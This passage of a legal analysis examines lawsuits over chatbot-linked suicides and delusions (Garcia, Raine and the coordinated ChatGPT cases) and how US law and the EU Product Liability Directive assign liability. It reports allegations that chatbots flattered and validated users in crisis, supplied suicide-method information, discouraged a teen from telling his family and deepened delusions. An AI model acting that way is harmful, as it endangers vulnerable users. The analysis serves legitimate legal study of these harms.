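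The defence can reply that the Supreme Court counted a player's interaction with the virtual world among its reasons for protecting video games. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois court rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users, partly because "addictive" seemed to be another word for "engaging". Goldman criticises Conway for not discussing that case. A company afraid of liability might also make its chatbot more guarded with everyone, and other users would then lose something.

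A later ruling on social media gives some support to the argument from personalisation. A judge refused to block a California law that restricts algorithmic feeds for children without their parents' consent, and described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge also did not regard such predictive algorithms as protected speech. But a feed arranges posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes new sentences, which look much more like speech. The dispute also extends to general chatbots. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow is arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting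 Suit*.

Character Technologies and Google asked Conway for permission to appeal *Garcia* immediately, which might have let an appeals court settle some of this. Outside groups tried to support them, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway declined to consider the outside briefs, which she found unhelpful, Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

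The judge refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. Her first reason suggests that she expected some claims, presumably those about design, to survive even if the chatbot's output was speech.

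### The settlement and the five questions

In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. Court filings described the Florida agreement as a mediated settlement in principle of all claims. According to the Associated Press (2026), judges still had to approve the settlements, and none of the filings disclosed the terms, including how much the families received or whether the company promised to change or study its product. Kentucky's separate suit against the company was not among the five.

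The ruling partly answers each of the five questions. Under Conway's reasoning, the company that runs the app owes the duty, and a closely involved supplier may share the liability. She left open whether Garcia could sue the founders personally in Florida. The duty begins when a company releases a risky product, but a family can sue only after an injury. The ruling does not require anyone to measure effects over time. The defences include free speech and the argument that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. Conway did not rule on whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation, or on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

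The cost of a breach is the hardest to assess. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were only part of the problem. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's reporting for the company's finances.

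A buyer has since bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney has bid $20 million for a licence and certain other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18, whose use of the app the company had already limited. A court will consider both deals on December 7 and 8. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, people with existing claims generally could not pursue the new owner and would have to compete with other creditors for the old company's money. Google's possible liability as a supplier would then matter much more to them.

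### What a trial would have had to decide

A jury would have had to decide whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death. Garcia could have cited his journal and his decline after he began using the app. The defendants could have cited the therapist's view that social media was responsible, although the therapist had not known about the chatbot. Both sides would have needed evidence about Sewell's mental health before April 2023. The studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues would have been of limited help because they studied adults, and Sewell was 14.

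The jury would also have had to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done in 2023. Age checks, time limits, warnings to parents and referrals to crisis services were all possible answers, and the experts might have disagreed about which would have helped Sewell.

A trial might still not have settled how much testing is enough. Garcia's complaint described both alarming individual replies and a decline that lasted about ten months. If jurors had found that better age checks or safer replies would have prevented the death, they could have held the company liable without deciding whether it should have studied its users over time. A case like the student's, in which no single reply was alarming, would make that question much harder to avoid.

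## The coordinated ChatGPT cases in California

*Garcia* settled, so no jury decided what a chatbot company owes its users. The next chance may come in San Francisco, where one judge is handling 33 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, delusions and other harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. They are officially called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, a California procedure that brings similar suits from different counties before a single judge. Unlike a class action, it keeps each suit separate. The judge can decide shared legal questions and organise discovery once, but every plaintiff must still prove that ChatGPT harmed a particular person.

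### From one suit to 33

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these suits in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Seven more followed on one day in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

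Lawyers for those seven plaintiffs asked for coordination, and OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of a murdered woman's estate, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases in February 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). He also halted all argument over OpenAI's challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. The Raines had sued more than two months before anyone else in the group, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay.

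Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On December 1, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 and treated the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as unresolved. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's challenges to the complaints or set a trial date.

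The early complaints are mostly about GPT-4o. One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark existential ideas that Mathias had not asked about, and continued the conversation when he wrote about killing himself. He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias died about six months after OpenAI reported much better scores on conversations about suicide. If the case reaches discovery, the evidence could show how far those scores carried over to real use.

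### Adam Raine's case

Adam started much as the invented student did, using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and telling it about his anxiety by late autumn. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The Raines say ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. He died on April 11. Unlike the student, his parents can therefore point to many replies that are alarming on their own.

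The Raines argue that ChatGPT was working as OpenAI designed it when it stored intimate details in its memory, acted like a human, validated whatever Adam expressed, and tended to prompt him for another message. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI told it instead to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines call this contradictory because OpenAI also told the model not to encourage self-harm.

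OpenAI could defend the change, since a distressed person may do worse with a flat refusal than with a sympathetic reply that suggests help. The alleged failure to cut off conversations that had become dangerous is harder to justify. The Raines say OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A safeguard the company had already built is convincing evidence that a safer design was feasible.

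The Raines also allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch and that OpenAI compressed its safety testing to meet the new date. This would help show carelessness, but they would still need to connect it to Adam's death. Longer testing of single replies might have missed a problem that developed over seven months.

The complaint has seven counts. The first four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The fifth is under California's unfair competition law. The last two are wrongful death, which compensates the parents for their own loss, and a survival action, which lets them pursue claims Adam could have brought had he lived. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability counts would probably fail, but the negligence counts could continue. The unfair competition count requires a loss of money or property,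 and Adam had paid for a ChatGPT subscription.

OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

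A hundred referrals is a small number compared with the 300 chats a day that Adam was having by April, according to his parents. The number also helps their case, because if ChatGPT suggested help a hundred times, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that nothing in the conversations revealed the danger.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from seeking help with self-harm or getting around safeguards. This defence looks weak against his parents, because California lets minors disown most contracts and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse. It is highly foreseeable that a suicidal teenager would break a rule against discussing suicide. The terms might matter more in an adult's case, because a jury can reduce damages for a plaintiff's own carelessness.

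### An adult's suicide, a delusion and a murder

Most of the people in the first eight cases were adults. Five cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One of them, Joshua Enneking, died by suicide at 26. His mother, Karen, alleges that OpenAI's strategy was to release powerful products to the public and learn from what happened, according to Tech Justice Law, which also represented Garcia. Age checks and parental controls would not have protected Joshua, so her case depends on what OpenAI owes an adult. The alleged strategy is also hard to defend without good research, since a company can learn from what happens to its users only if it keeps track of them.

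A California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes what seems to be the same suit, filed in July 2026. Because the man survived, he can testify about his own experience, which no bereaved family can offer. But OpenAI can argue that mania and delusions are known features of his illness.

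The murder case now consists of two lawsuits. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her. His own estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His estate claims that he was also a victim of ChatGPT.

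OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that suit because it largely overlapped with the state case. He refused in April 2026, citing "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he was applying the Colorado River doctrine, under which federal courts sometimes defer to a parallel state case. His ruling lets both suits proceed but does not establish that OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother a duty. A federal court might now decide that question before Schulman does. Its decision would not bind him, but he would probably consider it.

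### How California decides whether a duty exists

California's default rule on duty of care favours the plaintiffs. Section 1714 of its Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. A defendant who creates a risk of harm owes a duty unless a statute or a court makes an exception. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the considerations that can justify an exception. Some concern foreseeability, including how closely the conduct is connected to the injury, and others concern policy, such as moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on defendants and the availability of insurance.

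Judges apply this list to a whole category of conduct and leave the details of the case to the jury. Schulman would therefore ask something like whether the law should exempt companies whose chatbots hold long conversations with suicidal users, not whether OpenAI should have foreseen Adam's death. Put that way, an exemption looks hard to justify, particularly because OpenAI itself has estimated how many such conversations take place.

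In August 2026 the same court issued a ruling that is more helpful to OpenAI. The plaintiffs in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) had taken an HIV drug, TDF, and said it had injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that the drug was not defective, but complained that its maker, Gilead, had delayed a safer drug, TAF, to protect its profits. The majority, in an opinion by Justice Groban, held that Gilead had no duty to develop TAF sooner. The company's early evidence came from a two-week trial with 30 people, which cannot establish that one drug is safer than another. Whether the delay caused any injury also depended on larger trials, the regulator's approval and each doctor's choice of prescription.

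Groban went further and expressed "substantial doubt" that a drug manufacturer's duty of care extends beyond selling products free from defects. He left that question open, but much of his reasoning applies to manufacturers in general. He thought that without a defect requirement, juries could second-guess almost any research and development decision.

The ruling hurts the Raines' case less than a summary of it suggests. They claim that the version of ChatGPT Adam used was defective, not that it was sound but OpenAI should have released something better. California's test for a defect considers whether a safer design was available, and jurors weigh how serious and likely the danger was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of that design. Having ChatGPT end a conversation requires no clinical trial or regulatory approval, although OpenAI could still argue that it would leave some users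 worse off.

*Gilead* is a bigger problem for the student. Suppose she can't identify any defect and argues only that a careful company would have tracked how its users were doing over several months. OpenAI could reply that this is the kind of free-standing duty that Groban doubted. She would do better to argue that such research would have revealed a defect, or a danger that called for a warning. A failure-to-warn claim would require her to show that OpenAI knew or had reason to know of the danger.

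Courts judge foreseeability on the information available at the time, which gives companies an incentive not to study long-term effects. If none of them does, each can more easily argue that nobody could have foreseen a user's slow decline. OpenAI is poorly placed to argue this because four of its employees co-wrote the 2025 trial that linked heavier use to loneliness and dependence. The link was only a correlation, but a company can have reason to investigate or warn before it has proof.

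OpenAI may also struggle to combine *Gilead* with its argument that ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes that argument as one of the main disputes in the coordinated cases. Conway accepted part of Garcia's product claim in Florida, but her ruling does not bind a California court. If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service, OpenAI escapes strict liability. But Groban's doubts came from decades of product cases, and a service provider would ordinarily owe the general duty in section 1714 without plaintiffs having to prove a defect. OpenAI would need some other authority to narrow that duty.

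Moral blame could also count against the company. Groban's examples of blameworthy conduct include ignoring a known but hidden danger, profiting from risks one created, and having greater control over those risks. The Raines allege all three. However, Groban warned that virtually every negligence suit against a business involves profit and unequal power, so the allegation about hidden danger probably matters most.

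OpenAI is making a different argument about duty in Florida, where a woman has sued over the shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument might help OpenAI against Adams's estate, since she was not the ChatGPT user. It would help much less where the person who died had described the danger in his own messages.

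### Suicide as an intervening cause

Even if OpenAI owed Adam a duty, it could argue that his suicide broke the chain of causation. Courts traditionally regarded suicide as a free act for which nobody else was responsible. California softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), under which a negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. A negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could have refrained. The standard is lower for a defendant who meant to cause serious distress, who is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

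This old test fits poorly when a death follows months of conversation. OpenAI could present Adam's long discussions as evidence of deliberation. His parents could answer that people with severe suicidal thoughts often plan, and that planning is not the same as control. They could also argue that a suicide cannot excuse a company whose safeguards existed to prevent suicides. *Gilead* gives them some support. Groban treated intervening conduct, by a third party or otherwise, as weakening the connection when it is independent of the defendant's carelessness, and the Raines say Adam's final decision was not independent of ChatGPT.

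OpenAI's best precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old man who died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot resembles a pastor more than a hospital, because it has no custody of its users and no professional licence. The court also worried that liability would deter people from seeking or offering help. Liability for chatbots could have the same effect, and some users are unwilling to confide in anyone else.

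But *Nally* was about counsellors who had failed to prevent a suicide, and nobody proved that they had made it more likely. The Raines say ChatGPT validated Adam's thoughts, supplied dangerous information and weakened his ties to his family. If they can prove this, *Nally* shouldn't defeat their claim, but it might if the evidence shows only that ChatGPT could have done more to help.

Four of the first eight suits also include a claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of carelessness. The petition for coordination, in the San Francisco Superior Court file, cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and aiding suicide. The aiding-suicide law covers people who deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. A plaintiff would find it very hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI did this deliberately, even if ChatGPT's replies had that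 effect.

### Prior illness, and the verdict against Meta and YouTube

Many of the plaintiffs, or the relatives they lost, were unwell before they confided in ChatGPT. This does not automatically defeat their claims. Under California's "substantial factor" test, a defendant's conduct need not be the only cause of an injury, or even the largest. A defendant may also be liable for making an existing condition worse. But the plaintiff loses if the same harm would have happened anyway, as OpenAI says it would have in Adam's case.

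A Los Angeles jury decided a similar dispute in March 2026, in the first trial from a separate group of coordinated cases about social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. She said that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had hooked her and contributed to depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Instagram's owner, Meta, blamed her difficult home life. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

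The jurors found that the two remaining companies, Meta and YouTube, had each been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and should have warned users of a danger they knew or should have known about. They also found that each company's negligence and failure to warn were both substantial factors in harming K.G.M. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

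The jurors could combine research about young people in general with testimony about K.G.M.'s own life. The questions did not require them to find that she would have been healthy without social media, or to calculate how far it had raised her risk. This matters for the ChatGPT cases because few plaintiffs could prove causation from the existing trials of chatbots alone. A plaintiff with detailed logs, a clear change in behaviour and a doctor who can explain it might still persuade a jury.

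The same freedom makes verdicts unpredictable, and another jury might have found the home life more important. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported that in September 2026 the social media companies and the next group of plaintiffs were arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. These are bellwether trials, in which the parties try a few cases first to learn how juries respond to the evidence. The ChatGPT cases will probably involve equally fierce disputes. OpenAI will want jurors to hear about every earlier diagnosis, bereavement and family quarrel, and the plaintiffs will want them to focus on what changed after the conversations began.

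The man with bipolar disorder may have difficulty separating the course of his illness from any effect of ChatGPT. His doctors could compare this episode with earlier ones, if he had any, and look at whether its severity followed the conversations. Sycophancy is a plausible mechanism, since a person in a manic state may need contradiction and a sycophantic model tends to agree. The jury would also need evidence that a less agreeable chatbot would have made a difference to him.

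### Section 230 when the model writes the text

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many suits over what their users post. In K.G.M.'s trial, the jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw and consider only the platforms' design.

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information. ChatGPT's replies to Adam came from a model that OpenAI trained and runs, not from another user. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the Section 230 defence will fail for this reason. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about Google's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that the statute might not cover AI-generated text.

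OpenAI could reply that users shape the model's answers with their prompts and that the model learned from other people's writing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court distinguished a website that supplies neutral tools from one that helps develop unlawful content. If a user asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in his own essay, most of the result is still his. But when the model composes an answer to a question about suicide, it does far more than pass on the user's words. The training argument is weaker still, because the reply did not exist until the model generated it.

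The plaintiffs can also rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents of two boys killed in a car crash said the filter had encouraged dangerous driving. Section 230 did not apply because the parents were not trying to hold Snap liable for anyone's post. Claims about ChatGPT's memory or its lack of a cut-off resemble the parents' claim.

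If Section 230 does not apply, a jury in a ChatGPT case could consider the chatbot's replies as well as its design. That would give the plaintiffs a considerable advantage over those in the social media cases. It would also make the First Amendment more important to OpenAI, since the more clearly a claim is about what ChatGPT wrote, the more it looks like a claim about speech.

### Plaintiffs with purely mental injuries

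Three of the first eight plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are alive and suing over harm to themselves. Courts have long been reluctant to compensate mental injury alone, which may make it harder for them to recover damages. Groban noted that the certainty of the plaintiff's injury, one of the *Rowland* considerations, matters mainly when the only harm is intangible, such as emotional distress. This consideration did not help Gilead because its patients alleged physical injuries, but it could help OpenAI against a plaintiff whose only injury is a delusion or a period of severe dependence. Such a plaintiff could invoke California's "direct victim" rule, arguing that ChatGPT had taken on a role in their emotional life.

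K.G.M.'s verdict is encouraging for living plaintiffs because she recovered damages for mental harm even though no one had died. But an appeals court may still reverse it, and she was a child when she began using the platforms. For an adult such as the student, a psychiatrist's diagnosis would do much to answer the concern about certainty.

The man with bipolar disorder may not be limited to claiming for psychological harm. If he injured himself when he attempted suicide, he could claim for the physical injury and treat the delusions as part of its cause. This is an uncomfortable result, because a user with the same delusions whose family intervened before the attempt might have a weaker case.

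### The five questions

The parties disagree about who owes the duty. The Raines are suing three OpenAI companies, Altman personally, and unnamed employees and investors, and some other plaintiffs have added Microsoft. Most of the claims require an injury, so a user who has only noticed that ChatGPT is sycophantic can't bring them, though paying for a subscription may be enough for the unfair competition claim.

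OpenAI's strongest defence depends on the plaintiff. Against a bereaved family it will probably be causation, based on both prior illness and the suicide itself. Against a survivor it may be the rules on purely mental injury. The argument that ChatGPT is a service would help in every case, but only against strict liability claims.

None of these claims would directly require OpenAI to measure how use affects people over time. But the Raines seek damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. A judge who granted the order could in principle also require OpenAI to check whether the safeguards worked, which might mean following users beyond a single conversation. Such an order would come only after a trial or as part of a settlement.

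Nobody yet knows how large the damages could be. If the plaintiffs in each of the 33 suits won $6 million, as K.G.M. did, the total would be $198 million, or $300 million for 50 suits. Juries could award much more for a death, or nothing at all. A company with more than a billion weekly users could pay sums like these and leave its product largely unchanged. A ruling that ChatGPT's design is defective would be a much bigger problem for it, because other users could then bring the same claim.

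## The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, which might spare it strict liability in California, is therefore unlikely to succeed in Europe. The directive, which replaces one from 1985, also expressly covers mental illness and makes it easier for claimants to prove a case against a company whose technology they cannot inspect.

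### Software as a product

According to recital 13 of the directive, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Free apps also count as products if a business supplies them. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of a European law that explain its purpose and guide courts in interpreting it.

The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, which may revive part of the American dispute. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies are information and that only the software around them is a product, much as Judge Conway separated design from ideas in *Garcia*. The exclusion is probably better read as protecting publishers of fixed content, because the recital refers to software causing damage "through its execution", and a chatbot's model must run to produce a reply. Courts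 will have to settle the point, and a ruling for OpenAI would bar many claims about sycophancy.

Many companion apps run on another company's model. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the injured person can sue both companies and recover the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a company that builds a commercial companion on it is liable for defects in that software.

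The new rules apply to products released after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products released before that day, so neither directive would have covered products released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording in May.

Existing versions of ChatGPT therefore start out under the old rules. A later update can bring a product under the new ones only if it is a "substantial modification", according to law firm Jones Day's overview, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment had not foreseen, and also increases the danger or creates a new one. A small bug fix would not qualify,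 but giving a homework helper a warmer personality and a long memory might. Lawyers will probably also argue over whether a new model is a modification of ChatGPT or a new product.

### Diagnosable illness, and harm that falls short of it

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A claimant doesn't need a physical injury, a narrow escape from danger or a special relationship with the company. The invented student would face these obstacles in many American courts, but under Article 6 her diagnosis of severe depression can meet the requirement for psychological harm. Recital 21 is a little stricter. It describes harm that doctors have certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Courts should consider the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, among other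 things.

This changes little in Germany. The government explains in its reasons for the German bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*) that the country's highest civil court already treats recognised mental illness as an injury to health.

Loneliness and losing touch with friends are not diagnoses. The status of dependence is less clear. The WHO's classification includes gaming disorder, so compulsive use of software can be an illness, but it has no separate entry for dependence on a chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion for ten hours a day might therefore need a diagnosis of something else, such as depression or anxiety, before she could claim. A psychotic disorder would qualify, but a man who was otherwise well and whom a chatbot had persuaded that he was a mathematical genius would probably receive no compensation.

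The requirement keeps out trivial claims, but it may also exclude the harms for which a claimant has the best evidence. The trials described earlier mostly found effects on loneliness, dependence and contact with other people, none of which qualifies by itself, rather than on depression or anxiety.

Once a user has a qualifying illness, the company must compensate her for resulting financial losses, such as therapy bills and lost earnings. National law determines whether she also receives money for pain and suffering, and whether her parents can claim for their own distress. Member states may not cap a company's liability.

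### When a chatbot is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large can expect rather than what the individual claimant expected.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they take account of reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. Recital 31 gives lapses in concentration and the behaviour of children as examples. It is also easily foreseeable that people will confide in a homework app. OpenAI would therefore struggle to repeat its argument that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use, especially since Article 15 prevents manufacturers from limiting their liability by contract. A company also cannot make a dangerous design acceptable by listing every possible side effect.

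Courts also consider the specific needs of the product's intended users. A company that advertises a companion to lonely people must make it safe enough for lonely people. This factor is less useful against a general chatbot, which OpenAI intends for almost everyone, so the student would rely on foreseeable use instead.

A product's ability to keep learning also matters. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A chatbot's underlying model usually stays the same during a conversation, but its memory can change how it responds to a particular user, and a court could reasonably regard that as learning. If the chatbot became more agreeable as it stored more of the student's preferences, the company could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had planned the change.

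Releasing a better product does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. OpenAI's improved scores on emotional reliance would therefore not be enough to prove that an older version of ChatGPT was defective, though a claimant could use them as evidence that a safer design was possible.

### Access to the company's evidence

Courts in some member states have traditionally given claimants little access to an opponent's files. Article 9 brings them somewhat closer to American discovery.

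The student would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her chat logs, her diagnosis and a published study might be sufficient. She could then ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests for emotional reliance or its data on heavy users. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also make the company present technical material in an understandable form. The company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, but it does not have to do new research.

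*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, warns companies that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. An in-house lawyer's memo about the risks of a companion feature could therefore end up in court.

The company can also request evidence from the student. The German government expects members of the public to face disclosure orders only in rare cases. That seems optimistic for claims about depression, because a defendant will nearly always want medical records from before the first conversation with the chatbot.

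### Presumptions of defect and causation

A person claiming compensation under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Article 10 allows courts to presume the defect or the link in certain situations, but the company can always try to rebut the presumption.

The court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose. It also presumes this if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A chatbot that agrees with someone every night for eight months is working much as it normally does, so it is not malfunctioning in that sense.

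The presumption triggered by withheld documents covers only the defect, so it would not be enough for the student to win her case. A separate presumption covers causation, and it applies when the claimant has established a defect and her injury is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. Under recital 47, courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are very few about depression and chatbots. It is also unclear whether a defect that is only presumed counts as established. If it does, a company that withheld its research could face both presumptions.

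Article 10(4) is probably more important for AI. If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her illness. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity. The student would not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

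How much this helps claimants depends on what "likely" means, which the directive does not define. The rule lowers the standard of proof considerably in countries where courts normally require a high degree of probability. It may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true.

If "likely" means more than an even chance, group-level figures like those of Kirk and colleagues would still be too weak on their own. But recital 48 requires only that the defect be "a likely cause", and a court could accept the defect as one of several likely causes. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties". That wording may conflict with the directive's general rule that national law may not give more or less protection than the directive does.

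### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This "development risk defence" depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer itself knew. OpenAI, for example, could not rely on its own lack of long-term research if academics had already found the problem.

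For a kettle, the relevant time is usually when it goes on sale, but a chatbot company keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates. Under recital 52, the state of knowledge during that whole period counts, so a study that appeared in the sixth month of the student's use could undermine the defence. Article 11 is less clear because it gives the time of release and the period of control as alternatives. A company might argue that meeting the defence at the time of release is enough.

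Manufacturers can also normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after release. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update or the lack of an update necessary for safety. For example, they could not use it for a defect caused by an update that made a chatbot more sycophantic.

A company could invoke the development risk defence by arguing that nobody yet knows how to detect dependence that develops over a year. But researchers have long followed groups of people over time, so a claimant could respond that a defect is discoverable if ordinary research methods would have revealed it, even if nobody had used them. This reading seems more natural, though some effects may be too rare or too slow for any feasible study to find. Member states can also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue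 to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it except for genetically engineered products.

A claimant must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about her illness, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period.

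### Whether the rules reward testing

Under the directive, liability does not depend on what the company knew, whereas it can in a Californian failure-to-warn claim. Testing can help a company rebut a presumption. If a court presumed that a chatbot had caused the student's depression, the company's best evidence against this might be a year-long study in which heavy users did no worse than similar people. Tests of only replies and conversations would be much weaker evidence.

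The disclosure rules can discourage companies from testing their chatbots. A company with an alarming study must hand it over or face a presumption that its product is defective, while a company that never did the study has nothing to disclose. The lack of research may also make it harder for a claimant to show that her claim is plausible. The directive therefore rewards testing mainly for companies that expect good results, even though users of other companies' chatbots need that testing more.

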